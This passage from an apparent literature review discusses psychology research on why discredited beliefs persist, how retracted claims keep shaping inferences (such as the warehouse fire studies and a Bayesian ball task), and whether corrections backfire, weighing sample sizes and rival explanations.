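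On the first measure, nearly all the difference between explaining and not explaining came from the students who had read that cautious people do better. They ended at −35.3 if they had explained the finding and −14.0 if they had not. Students who had read that risk takers do better ended at +39.0 with an explanation and +39.5 without one. The other two measures show the same tendency. One possible reason is that the brave firefighter is familiar and comes to mind without prompting, whereas the careful firefighter takes some thought. The control group in the first experiment already leaned towards risk takers, which is consistent with this. With ten students in a group, though, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

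Students who wrote nothing still kept 39% of the effect, so perseverance doesn't require a written explanation. They may have explained things to themselves without being asked, as people often do. But that possibility makes the account harder to refute, because a supporter can attribute any perseverance in this group to explanations that nobody observed.

The experiment also had no group that explained the relationship and whose evidence was not then discredited, so explaining could have made the belief stronger from the start without making it more resistant to debriefing. Other experiments suggest that explaining does strengthen belief. In three experiments with 476 people in total, participants who tried to explain the claims in science headlines then rated them as more likely to be true than participants who retyped the headlines, wrote down their thoughts about them, or just read them.

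### Which explanations matter

Some students in the first firefighter experiment misunderstood the writing task, which gave Anderson and colleagues an unplanned comparison. These students described how the two cases showed that risk takers did better, instead of explaining why they might. They spent as much time and effort as the others but produced no general principle that did not depend on the cases. After the debriefing, students who had written a general principle held on to the theory significantly more than those who had only restated the cases.

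This is a correlation, and students who were already convinced of the theory may have found general reasons easier to write. In the second experiment the correlation was in the same direction but wasn't significant. Only twenty students in that experiment wrote explanations, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Anderson, New and Speer (1985), in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, measured the reasons more directly. They used the firefighter materials again, debriefed half the participants, and asked everyone what they believed. Then everyone wrote explanations of both the theory in their booklet and its opposite. If the explanation account is right, a person's belief should follow the balance of arguments that come to mind, and it did. The arguments people produced showed the same pattern as their beliefs, and within the same condition, people with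 more arguments for one theory also leaned further toward it.

Some of the perseverance remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for participants' arguments. This could mean that something besides explanation sustains beliefs. It could also mean that a short written answer is a poor measure of all the arguments a person has available, in which case some of the effect would remain after the adjustment even if arguments caused all of it. Participants also reported their beliefs before their arguments, so they may have been writing down justifications for what they had just said.

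Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, asked whether it matters who comes up with the explanation. In his first experiment, people who came up with their own explanation of an outcome continued to believe in the outcome more strongly, after learning that it had not happened, than people who read the experimenter's explanation. The two groups did not differ in this way when the outcome was not discredited. This partly fills the gap in the firefighter design, because people's own explanations specifically affected how well the belief survived discrediting.

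In Davies's second experiment, judges rated the explanations he provided above the ones participants invented. Participants still held on more to outcomes they had explained themselves than to outcomes explained for them, so the quality of the explanations can't fully account for the difference.

In the third experiment, people who had made up an explanation could think of fewer reasons against it than people who had only read one. Davies discusses this in terms of output interference, the tendency for recalling some things to make related things harder to recall. Someone who has just worked out why a bold firefighter would succeed has trouble thinking of why a cautious one would. Someone who has read an argument for the bold firefighter has less trouble, even when that argument is as good or better. On this view, failing to think of counterarguments matters as much to a belief's persistence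 as still having the original argument.

Asking people for explanations doesn't always strengthen perseverance. In one experiment, some people had to list many reasons for a reported outcome and others only a few. After the debriefing, those who listed many showed no perseverance, and they rated the outcome as less likely than people who had listed few reasons or none. If more reasons meant more perseverance, the opposite would have happened. The likely cause is that the first few reasons come easily and later ones don't, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the case is weak. So the explanation account has to depend on how easily reasons come to mind rather than how many a person lists.

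### Denials that leave the claim in mind

In *The Transparency of Denial* (1985), Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff propose that people can't understand a denial without thinking of what it denies. A student who hears "you did not really get 24 right" has to think about getting 24 right. When someone later asks how well she did, the number comes to mind again and raises her estimate, even though she remembers that it was false. This explanation is consistent with the firefighter experiments, in which students could accurately describe the denial they had been given.

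If perseverance works this way, it should make little difference whether people learn that a score is false before or after they receive it. On the explanation account, a warning beforehand should prevent perseverance altogether, because a person who knows in advance that a score will be false has nothing to explain.

Wegner and colleagues studied 92 students, some of whom learned before a task that their feedback on it would be false. These students' estimates of how well they had performed still followed the feedback, but their ratings of their own ability did not.

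The performance estimates are a problem for the explanation account because they shifted with feedback that the students had never had any reason to believe. People might explain outcomes even when they know them to be unreal, and Davies provides some support for this, having found the same advantage for people's own explanations when the outcomes were hypothetical. But the obvious explanation for a high score is high ability. If the students had been explaining their scores to themselves, their ability ratings should have changed first and their performance estimates should have followed. Instead, the estimates changed without the ratings, so something other than explanation must have changed them.

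Anchoring, a more ordinary effect, might be enough to explain why the beliefs persist. People who have a number in mind tend to start from it and adjust too little, even if they know it is irrelevant. Anchoring would likely affect participants' estimates of how many notes they got right, because those estimates are the same kind of number as the false score. It would be less likely to affect their ratings of their sensitivity to other people, which are less like the score.

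The explanation account survives only for conclusions that go beyond the evidence. In the suicide-note experiments, participants believed their scores for a while, and their ratings of their ability persisted after the debriefing. The students whom Wegner and colleagues warned never believed their scores, and their ratings of their ability did not follow the scores. It looks as if people have to take evidence seriously for a time before they draw a lasting conclusion from it about their abilities, or about firefighters. This inference rests on comparing two studies with different participants and procedures, and a single experiment with 92 students could have missed a small effect on ability.

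The denial account also has difficulties. In the first firefighter experiment, the students who only restated the cases rehearsed the material that the experimenters later denied. If perseverance came from having the denied claim in mind, these students should have persisted in their beliefs at least as much as those who wrote about danger and bravery, but they persisted less. The account also suggests that repeating a falsehood to deny it should do some harm, yet Greenspan and Loftus's enhanced debriefing worked when it named the false details.

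### Wanting to go on believing

Vanity is not the main reason discredited beliefs persist, though it could affect how much they persist. It would lead people to keep flattering beliefs and drop unflattering ones. But in the suicide-note experiments, people given low scores still tended to think they were bad at the task after learning the scores were fake, and observers also tended to keep their beliefs about the scorers' ability.

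In *Self-enhancement and belief perseverance* (2008), Guenther and Alicke tested whether self-enhancement affects belief perseverance. Participants did a word-identification task while observers watched, and the experimenters gave invented reports of the participants' success or failure. After the experimenters discredited a success, participants and observers persisted equally in their beliefs about the participant's ability. After they discredited a failure, participants rated their own performance significantly higher than observers did, so they were better than observers at discarding bad news about themselves.

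The experiment found no sign of a motive to keep flattering beliefs in the success condition, where it should have appeared. It did find a motive that helps people recover from a discredited failure, which weakens perseverance. Observers persevered in both conditions even though they had nothing at stake, so something other than motive must produce the effect.

Cognitive dissonance is another kind of motive, and textbooks often cite it to explain why people refuse to change their minds. The term, from a theory Leon Festinger set out in 1957, means the discomfort of having two or more inconsistent thoughts, which people try to relieve, often by changing one of them. Applied to belief perseverance, the theory would say that a student who has claimed that risk takers make better firefighters, and then learns that she had no grounds for the claim, goes on believing it to avoid the discomfort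 of having been wrong.

Dissonance theory doesn't predict much discomfort here. According to Anderson and colleagues, dissonance should be strongest when people freely choose to do something for little reason and with real consequences. Their students were following instructions, had a good reason for what they did, and lost nothing by being wrong about firefighters.

The evidence for dissonance is also weaker than it once seemed. Researchers have most often studied dissonance with a procedure called induced compliance, in which people write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter tells some of them that writing it is voluntary and tells the others to write it. According to the theory, those who chose to write the essay bring their attitude closer to it because they cannot blame the experimenter for the inconsistency, as the others can.

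Many studies reported this result, usually with about twenty people in each group. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based their test on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and found a very large difference of 2.4 standard deviations. The replication tested 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Two groups wrote essays against their own view, which at nearly all the laboratories meant arguing for higher tuition fees, and a third group wrote a neutral essay. The researchers registered their methods and main analyses before collecting the data, and calculated that 1,760 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for.

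Attitudes did not differ significantly between students who had a choice and those who did not. But students who argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than students who wrote the neutral essay.

This is a serious problem for the standard evidence for dissonance, but it bears only indirectly on belief perseverance, because none of the students received false evidence or learned that it was false. It also doesn't refute dissonance theory. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students who have no choice about an essay still write something they disagree with, so they may feel some dissonance too, and the theory has other experimental support that this study didn't examine. But explanations of perseverance can no longer assume that laboratories reliably produce dissonance by giving people a choice.

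The difference that did appear can also be explained without dissonance. Unlike the other students, those who argued for higher fees had to come up with reasons for them. If coming up with reasons makes a position more believable, as the headline and firefighter experiments suggest, their attitudes would have shifted whether or not they felt any discomfort. The explanation account therefore predicts the essay result as well as dissonance does.

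### What the remedies reveal

A remedy that acts on only one suspected cause of perseverance can also test whether that cause matters. Anderson and colleagues proposed such a remedy in 1980. If people persist because they have explained only one side, an experimenter could ask them after the debriefing to explain why the opposite might be true. Or the experimenter could have them list reasons for both sides before they see any evidence, as a kind of inoculation. Neither step gives people new information about whether the claim is true, removes the denied claim from their minds, or makes the belief less attractive.

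In *Inoculation and counter-explanation* (1982), Anderson reported that perseverance decreased when participants explained the opposite relationship after a debriefing. This is good evidence for the explanation account, particularly its assumption that people don't think of the opposite explanation unless prompted.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a similar remedy on two related biases. Their 150 participants either read new evidence on a social issue or tested an impression of someone's personality. There was no debriefing, so the study examined how people handle counterevidence and questions rather than discredited beliefs. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias in both cases and worked better than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

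If people were biased mainly because they weren't trying to be even-handed, the instruction to be fair should have helped a good deal. They seem instead to have needed a specific alternative in front of them, which fits Davies's finding that people who have explained one side struggle to think of reasons for the other.

This remedy can backfire when people are asked for too many reasons. People who had to list many reasons for an alternative outcome came to see the discredited outcome as more likely, and persevered more than people who had listed only a few. The opposite result for reasons in favour presumably has the same cause. Someone who struggles to find an eighth reason against a belief may conclude that there are few good ones. Asking for two or three is probably better.

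Siebert and Siebert compared three remedies: explaining the opposite; awareness training, which teaches people about belief perseverance, much as a process debriefing does; and counter-speech, which answers the misinformation with opposing arguments. Counter-speech did the most to bring opinions back to their baseline, with a very large effect. The other two were about equally effective, with medium effects.

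The success of counter-speech doesn't help much in choosing between the accounts. Counter-speech gives people new reasons against the claim, so it is closer to counterevidence than to discrediting, and good counterevidence should weaken a belief whatever was sustaining it. The result for awareness training is harder to explain under a strict version of the explanation account, which predicts little effect because the training doesn't offer a rival explanation. Perhaps people who know about the bias look for opposing arguments themselves. Or, as with process debriefing, they may just be giving the expected answer.

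### Different beliefs, different causes

For general theories and for judgments about a person's character or talents, explanation is the best supported of the three accounts. Its main evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people to explain or not, and Davies's experiments and the remedies also support it. But it can't easily explain why people's estimates follow a score that they knew from the start to be false. The denial account explains those estimates better, perhaps in the modest form of anchoring. Motive explains the least, since it accounts for people's quicker recovery from a discredited failure but not for why onlookers with no stake go on believing.

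The 39% that survived in students who were debriefed without being asked to explain anything is the hardest figure to attribute to a cause. Private explanations could account for all of it, or lingering use of the denied cases could account for some. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the firefighter booklets, telling half of the participants in advance that the cases are fictitious, and asking half of each group to write an explanation. If the forewarned people who wrote nothing still leaned towards their booklet's theory, explanation would be an unlikely cause, because they would have had little reason to explain the cases. If they matched a control group, the denial account would be doubtful for general theories, and most of the 39% would probably come from explanations that people make up without being asked.

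## Retracted claims that still shape inferences

The denial account explained only part of the results of the debriefing experiments. It seems to better fit the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a retracted claim, usually a detail in a story, to explain what happened.

The best-known experiment is in Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), which adapted a story about a warehouse fire from an earlier study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Johnson and Seifert had already published experiments with the story in two conference papers, and the details below come from those.

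### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Early on, the fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started it. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, intense heat, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. In the eleventh, the investigator says that the closet was empty before the fire.

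The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages. Ten others required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Two more were about whether the students had noticed any corrections or contradictions.

A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the inferences that were consistent with a fire fed by carelessly stored paint and gas. An answer counted if it mentioned the paint or gas, mentioned the closet without indicating that it was empty, or blamed carelessness. The table gives the average count per student in this experiment and in a second one with 81 students.

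| What students read | Paint-and-gas inferences |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | |
| Paint and gas in the closet, no retraction | 3.88 |
| Paint and gas in the closet, then a retraction | 3.40 |
| Closet empty, paint and gas on sale in a shop across the street | 1.13 |
| **Experiment 2** | |
| Paint and gas in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas in the closet, then a retraction | 4.14 |
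| Paint and gas in the closet, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Closet empty from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 |

In the first experiment, the retraction made no statistically significant difference. With the shop group as the baseline, 83% of the claim's effect remained after the retraction, calculated as (3.40 − 1.13) ÷ (3.88 − 1.13). Yet 80% of the students who read the retraction recalled it.

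These counts don't measure belief. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. The others blamed causes such as faulty wiring and arson, or left the question blank. A student can think that bad wiring started the fire and still write "the paint" when asked where the fumes came from. The scoring is also generous because it counts answers that blame carelessness, which a student could do because of the wiring alone. That is probably one reason students who never read about paint in the closet still scored above zero.

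### How this differs from a debriefing

In a debriefing, the experimenter tells participants that the evidence was made up, so a student who learns that her score was random has no event left to explain. In the warehouse story, a character retracts only one detail, and readers still have to explain the smoke, the explosions and the fumes.

The retraction also provides counterevidence to the earlier report, because the investigator says that the closet was empty. If he had said only that his informants were unreliable, he would have discredited the report without contradicting it. A reader who accepts the retraction knows as much about the closet as one who learned from the start that it was empty, so the two should make about the same number of paint inferences. This gives a clear standard that doesn't depend on how strong the original evidence was.

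### A gap in the story, or a failure to remember in time

One possible explanation is that readers draw conclusions from the claim about paint and gas before they read the retraction, and then fail to correct them all. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested this by changing the position of the retraction. Some of their 64 students read it in the message straight after the claim, before they knew anything about smoke, explosions or fumes. Others read it near the end. If earlier conclusions were the problem, the early retraction should have led to fewer paint-and-gas inferences than the late one. Students who read it early made an average of 4.0 such inferences, against 3.5 for those who read it late and 1.3 for those who never read the claim. More than 90% of the students in both retraction groups remembered the retraction.

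So readers must often go back to the claim after they know it is false. Johnson and Seifert concede that the students may have drawn a few conclusions in the moment before the early retraction, but these seem unlikely to have matched everything the other group had time to infer.

The leading explanation of why readers fall back on a retracted claim is that the retraction leaves a gap in their mental model of the event. As Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Did he or didn't he?*, people build this model as they read, and removing the event's cause leaves it incomplete. This is uncomfortable, so they may prefer a complete model that is wrong to a correct but incomplete one.

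If that is right, giving readers another cause should weaken the retracted claim's influence, and in the second 1993 experiment it did. Some students read after the retraction that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums in suspicious circumstances. Their paint-and-gas inferences fell to 2.60, against 4.14 for students who read the retraction alone. Measured against the arson-only group, the share of the claim's effect that remained after the retraction fell from 92% to 23%. Students given the arson evidence also made nearly as many arson inferences (4.00) as students who had never read about the paint (4.33).

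The rags fill the gap, but they are also new evidence for arson, which gives anyone who learns about them less reason to blame anything else. The comparison with the arson-only group partly addresses this problem, because those students had the same evidence and reached nearly the same conclusions. But it can't show that the students who read only the retraction went wrong because they lacked a cause for the fire.

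People still mentioned the paint after reading about the new cause. Johnson and Seifert also counted every reference to the paint or gas that did not acknowledge the correction, including those in the written summaries. Students given arson as the new cause averaged 3.25 such references, barely fewer than the 3.47 among students whose story had no retraction. The arson-only group averaged 0.29.

The rival account is that a question about fumes brings the paint to mind, but the retraction either isn't recalled with it or was never properly linked to it in memory. The shop experiment contradicts the simplest version of this account, in which any mention of paint makes people think of paint. Of the students who read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, 80% could recall this, but they rarely used it. A version in which the question has to match the role the claim played in the story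 would still fit these results.

Evidence from warnings gives the memory account some support. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who were given a detailed warning about the effect before reading the story relied less on the false claim, but didn't stop relying on it. A warning doesn't fill any gap, but it might prompt people to check whether they have read a retraction.

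Later tests of the gap account have had mixed results. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* reports two experiments, using real and virtual spaces, on whether a change of location makes a retraction harder to fit into what people already know. Changing location did not make the retraction less effective in either experiment, and in the second, people who stayed in one location relied on the false claim more than those who moved. This goes against the mental-model account, although the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* presents evidence in favour of updating.

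Evidence is mixed on whether retracted claims still affect impressions of people. Mickelberg and colleagues had participants read 27 mostly mundane statements about a man called John. One said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and another made the affair more plausible by saying that he and his wife met with a marriage therapist. Some participants later read a retraction of the affair. In one of three such experiments, which used different misdeeds, the retracted claim continued to count against John. In the other two, participants discounted it fully.

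If retracted claims persist because they hold a story together, an isolated fact about John should be easy to drop, as earlier studies had found. The therapist statement was meant to supply the missing connection, but it didn't reliably bring the effect back. In the suicide-note experiments, by contrast, observers kept their impression of a stranger's ability after the debriefing. Those observers had watched someone perform a task and could have come up with their own explanation for the score, while John's readers had only a list.

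### Readers who do not accept the retraction

People can remember a retraction without believing it. In *Failure to accept retractions* (2020), O'Rear and Radvansky used a story about a minibus accident in which the passengers first appear to be elderly and then turn out not to be. Of the readers who remembered the correction, more than 40% did not believe it. Some of the continued influence effect may therefore come from people who have considered the retraction and rejected it. They may even have good reason to reject it if they trust whoever made the claim more than whoever withdrew it. O'Rear and Radvansky suggested that the effect might occur only in people who reject the retraction.

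Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, tested whether people still rely on retracted claims and how much the source of a retraction matters. In their first experiment, 53 students read short news stories, such as one about mass fish deaths that people blamed on a mining company. Near the end of each story, a named person denied the allegation. Ecker and Antonio varied how expert and how trustworthy this person seemed. They scored reliance on the original claim from 0 to 10.

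| Source of the retraction | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.31 |
| Low expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.04 |
| High expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.19 |
| Low expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.37 |
| High expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.33 |
| Highest on both | 4.55 |

The trustworthiness of a retraction's source lowered reliance on the retracted claim by about three quarters of a point, and the source's expertise made no detectable difference. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no significant effect, and even the best sources in the first experiment took less than one point off the score. These results agree with earlier work by Guillory and Geraci on a politician accused of taking a bribe. But according to Ecker and Antonio, a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found that the credibility of the retraction's source had no significant influence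 on the size of the effect, while the credibility of the original claim's source mattered a great deal.

The more strongly students believed a retraction, the less they relied on the false claim. But they rated their belief after answering the inference questions, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their answers. Ecker and Antonio's second experiment avoided this by having 68 students rate the credibility of each message from 0 to 3 as they read it. It also included a version of each story without the false claim, which the first experiment had lacked.

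This time the retractions did not reduce reliance on the claim at all. Reliance was 3.13 without the claim, 4.93 with the claim and no retraction, 5.24 with a retraction from a trustworthy source, and 5.88 with one from an untrustworthy source. Among the 23 students who gave the trustworthy retraction full marks for credibility, reliance was still 4.83, well above the baseline. Ecker and Antonio take this as evidence against the idea that the effect occurs only in people who don't believe the retraction.

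Their evidence counts against the strong claim, but not decisively. Students who give a retraction the top rating may give most things the top rating, including the original allegation, which makes it unclear what their rating of the retraction means. Ecker and Antonio acknowledge that rating every message may also have made the students unusually sceptical. On average, the students rated the false claims as more credible than the retractions. Disbelief probably accounts for a good part of the effect, but I'm not confident it accounts for all of it.

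### The usual size of the effect

*Retractions* (2025), by the economists Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, cites two meta-analyses, the one by Walter and Tukachinsky and an earlier one by Chan and colleagues (2017). The meta-analyses pooled experiments on subjects ranging from stories to advertising and retracted science, and both found that corrections do not fully correct beliefs.

Estimates of how much influence survives a retraction vary widely. Ecker and Antonio report that retractions in studies comparable to theirs roughly halved reliance on the false claim. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes the usual reduction as slight. These estimates are hard to compare, partly because readers who never saw the claim may make some of the same inferences. Suppose readers make four such inferences after an uncorrected claim, two after a retracted one, and one if they never saw the claim.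 The retraction has halved reliance, but only a third of the claim's effect remains.

The shares also vary widely with the experimental design. In the second warehouse experiment, they range from 23% to 92%, depending on whether the students had an alternative explanation. In Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, the share for a trustworthy retraction is 117%, although the difference from no retraction could easily be due to chance. An average across such different designs is a poor guide to the effect of any particular retraction.

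### Retractions without a story

Most of these experiments leave open what an ideal reader would have concluded. Gonçalves and colleagues used a task in which the right answer follows from Bayes' rule. A box contains one truth ball, which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and four noise balls, two of each colour. Participants see the colour of a ball drawn at random, but not whether it is the truth ball, and the ball goes back in the box. After each piece of information, they estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow, and they earn more on average for accurate estimates.

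If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow. Otherwise, two are. A yellow draw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2, which raises the probability that the truth ball is yellow from 50% to 60%. A second yellow draw raises it to 69%.

Now the computer picks one of the two draws at random and reveals that it was a noise ball. That draw gave no information, so the probability should return to 60%. If the participant instead sees a third draw, and it is blue, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 3 and the probability also returns to 60%. Both justify the same change, so if people respond to them differently, the reason must lie in how they process a retraction. The random choice matters because, if the computer retracted only noise balls, leaving a draw alone would also be evidence.

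In the main version, with 366 participants recruited online, a new draw moved people's estimates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and a retraction moved them 3.7 points less than an equivalent new draw. In log odds, the shortfall was about 55%. After a retraction, people's estimates were still 3.2 points away from where they would have been if they had never seen the retracted draw.

Neither explanation of the warehouse fire findings easily accounts for this. The task had no story in which a retraction could leave a gap, and the earlier draws stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. People also had no stake in the colour of a ball. The shortfall remained when the researchers asked for estimates only at the end of each round, so people were probably not just defending estimates they had already given.

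Gonçalves and colleagues think that retractions are harder to process than new draws. A yellow draw is direct evidence about the truth ball. When an earlier draw turns out to be noise, people must also consider what colour it was and what they would think without it, and this extra step is easy to get wrong. Consistent with this explanation, people took about 6% to 10% longer to respond to retractions, made larger errors, and gave more variable answers. They did better when the retraction concerned the most recent draw, where they only had to return to their previous estimate. The shortfall was then 35% to 40%.

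The shortfall is better established than the complexity explanation, because the researchers registered their prediction of a shortfall before collecting their first data and added the formal hypothesis about complexity later, after feedback. People underreacted most when a retraction supported what they already thought, for example when someone who leaned towards yellow learned that a blue draw had been noise. Complexity explains this pattern less well, because the researchers' measures of difficulty did not consistently follow it. The pattern also counts against the idea that people ignore retractions to protect their opinions, because these retractions would have strengthened those opinions.

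The box experiment shows that people underuse retractions even without a plot, a suspicious source or a failing memory. The warehouse readers may have had the same difficulty in addition to any gap or lapse of memory, but the experiment can't show how much of their error this difficulty caused.

### Retracted science

Retracting a paper for fabricated data discredits its evidence but leaves its hypothesis open. Gonçalves and colleagues give an example from research on how contact between people changes opinions. After a prominent study was found to contain fabricated evidence, Broockman and Kalla ran a real experiment in 2016 and found support for one of its key hypotheses. Someone who had rejected that hypothesis as disproved when the fabrication was discovered would have overcorrected.

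More often, scientists seem to keep using the retracted work. As of October 2023, seven of the ten most cited retracted articles in the Retraction Watch database had each received over a hundred citations since their retraction. Two of the other three had been retracted only that year. But a citation is weak evidence of belief, since a researcher may cite a retracted article to criticise it or may not know about the retraction.

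In the best-known public case, *The Lancet* retracted a paper that linked a childhood vaccine to autism, but many people still believe in the link. The gap account would explain this well, because the paper offered parents a cause for their child's condition and the retraction offered no other. But many of the believers never read the paper, some have probably never heard of the retraction, and others distrust the people who announced it. To isolate the effect of the retraction itself, a study has to compare people who read a finding and then its retraction with people who read neither.

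## Whether corrections backfire

The backfire effect is the idea that correcting a false claim makes people believe it more. If that were true, it would often be better to say nothing. In the vaccine case, people who read the paper and then its retraction would believe in the link with autism more firmly than people who read only the paper.

Researchers have proposed two ways a correction could backfire, which Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, call worldview and familiarity backfire. In worldview backfire, a correction threatens someone's politics or identity, so they argue against it and end up with more reasons for their belief than they had before. This is close to the explanation account of perseverance, except that the correction itself prompts people to think up reasons.

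A correction could backfire through the familiarity route without threatening people's worldview, because it usually has to repeat the false claim. People tend to rate statements they have seen or heard before as more likely to be true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Weeks later, the claim may still feel familiar when people have forgotten the denial. The most cited evidence for this is an unpublished article from 2007, in which people who read a "myths versus facts" pamphlet about vaccines ended up less favourable to vaccination than people who never saw it. The best-known evidence for the worldview route comes from political science.

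### The weapons experiment

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, had students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading statement. Some of the articles, chosen at random, then corrected it. Nyhan and Reifler tested 130 students in autumn 2005 and 197 in spring 2006.

The 2005 article reported a campaign speech in which President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them just before the invasion. Students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had had both the stockpiles and the programme, but that Saddam Hussein "was able to hide or destroy these weapons" before American troops arrived. One of the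 2006 articles quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, and its correction gave figures showing that revenue had fallen.

| Claim | Students | Agreed, no correction | Agreed, correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
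| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

In Nyhan and Reifler's experiments, corrections seem to have nearly doubled conservatives' agreement with the claims being corrected. But when they repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006, with a different article and a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They then looked separately at students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, and found that the correction had failed among the eight conservatives in that group.

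One experiment used a 2006 article about stem cells to test a mistaken belief that was more common among liberals, that Bush had banned the research. The correction worked for centrists and conservatives but made no significant difference to liberals, so it failed with them but did not backfire. Another experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, found no significant effect. Corrections therefore significantly increased belief in two of the five experiments, and only among conservatives.

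The groups were small. With 33 conservatives, the percentages in the first row must come from either 7 of 22 against 7 of 11, or 6 of 19 against 9 of 14. Either way, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about zero to about 65 points. Nyhan and Reifler's analysis, which used the full range of answers, was statistically significant. If corrections had no effect on the group most inclined to each mistake, two or more significant increases in five tests would occur only about 0.6% of the time. Chance alone is therefore a weak explanation, although choices about how to divide the students and analyse their answers can make such results considerably more likely.

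The wording of the first Iraq question may also have contributed. It combined the claim that the weapons existed with an explanation of why nobody had found them. A conservative who already believed in the weapons, and had just read that inspectors found none, might agree that Saddam had hidden them because that was the only way to keep the belief. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the simpler 2006 question may have left less room for counterarguments.

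Nyhan and Reifler doubt that distrust of the media explains the increase in belief after a correction, since people who distrust a correction should simply ignore it. But someone who thinks a news outlet is hostile may take its denial as evidence that the claim is true. In their 2006 experiment, it made no significant difference whether the articles students read were labelled *New York Times* or Fox News, but changing the label is a weak test of whether trust matters.

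### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, choosing polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely. No correction backfired. A Mind Hacks blog post about the study, *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), reports that corrections significantly improved the accuracy of beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

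In *The limitations of the backfire effect*, Haglin (2017) tried to replicate Nyhan and Reifler's work, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues list the study among the failures to find the effect. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter in an experiment that corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs whichever candidate people supported.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested attitudes as well as factual beliefs. In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed a nationally representative sample of roughly 2,100 Americans either no graphs or graphs from an invented study suggesting that gun control reduces or increases gun deaths and assaults. They had already asked people whether they supported stricter gun laws, so they could check whether those most likely to resist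 the evidence moved away from it. They found no such backlash in this experiment or their other two. They preregistered the designs and analyses of the gun-control study and one of the others. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight errors in the published article, including a wrong table, none of which changes its conclusions.

Guess and Coppock point out that if a group's average belief moves the wrong way, some members must have moved the wrong way too. If the average moves the right way, a minority could still have reacted against the evidence, since nobody can observe what the same person would have said without it. They suggest also checking the spread of answers, which would widen if a correction lowered most people's belief and raised a few people's. They report equal spreads in the gun-control study, but the standard deviations in the table are about the size of the standard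 errors, so this check provides little evidence. Large studies can show that backfire is not a group's usual response, but they can't show that it never happens.

Studies have also found little evidence that corrections backfire by making a falsehood more familiar. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite three, from 2013 and 2017. A team led by Ecker then tested claims that people had never heard before, since repetition should add the most familiarity to these. Their first experiment produced a small backfire, but in general people who read a new falsehood and its correction did not believe it more than people who had seen neither. This comparison is a stricter test of corrections than Wood and Porter's, because people who have never heard a claim have no reason to believe it.

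The blog post *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (The Logic of Science, 2026) lists fifteen studies published between 2013 and 2023 that found no backfire effect by either route.

### How noise creates backfirers

Many people report believing a claim more after a correction than before it, but random error in their answers is enough to produce this.

Suppose 160 people all believe a claim at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a correction lowers everyone's belief to 5. A survey asks them to rate their belief before and after the correction, but the question is vague, so each time a random quarter of them answer two points too low and another quarter two points too high. Before the correction, 40 people say 4. Afterwards, 10 of those 40 answer two points too high and say 7. Their answers have risen by three points, although their belief has fallen by one.

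A researcher who looked only at the corrected group and counted rises of two points or more would find 10 people who seemed to have reacted against the correction. If the same 160 people had never seen a correction, their belief would have stayed at 6, and 50 of them would have raised their answer by that much by chance. With a clearer question, on which answers were off by only one point, the number would have been 10 without a correction and none with it. Apparent backfire therefore depends heavily on how clear the question is, and an uncorrected group shows how much of it to expect.

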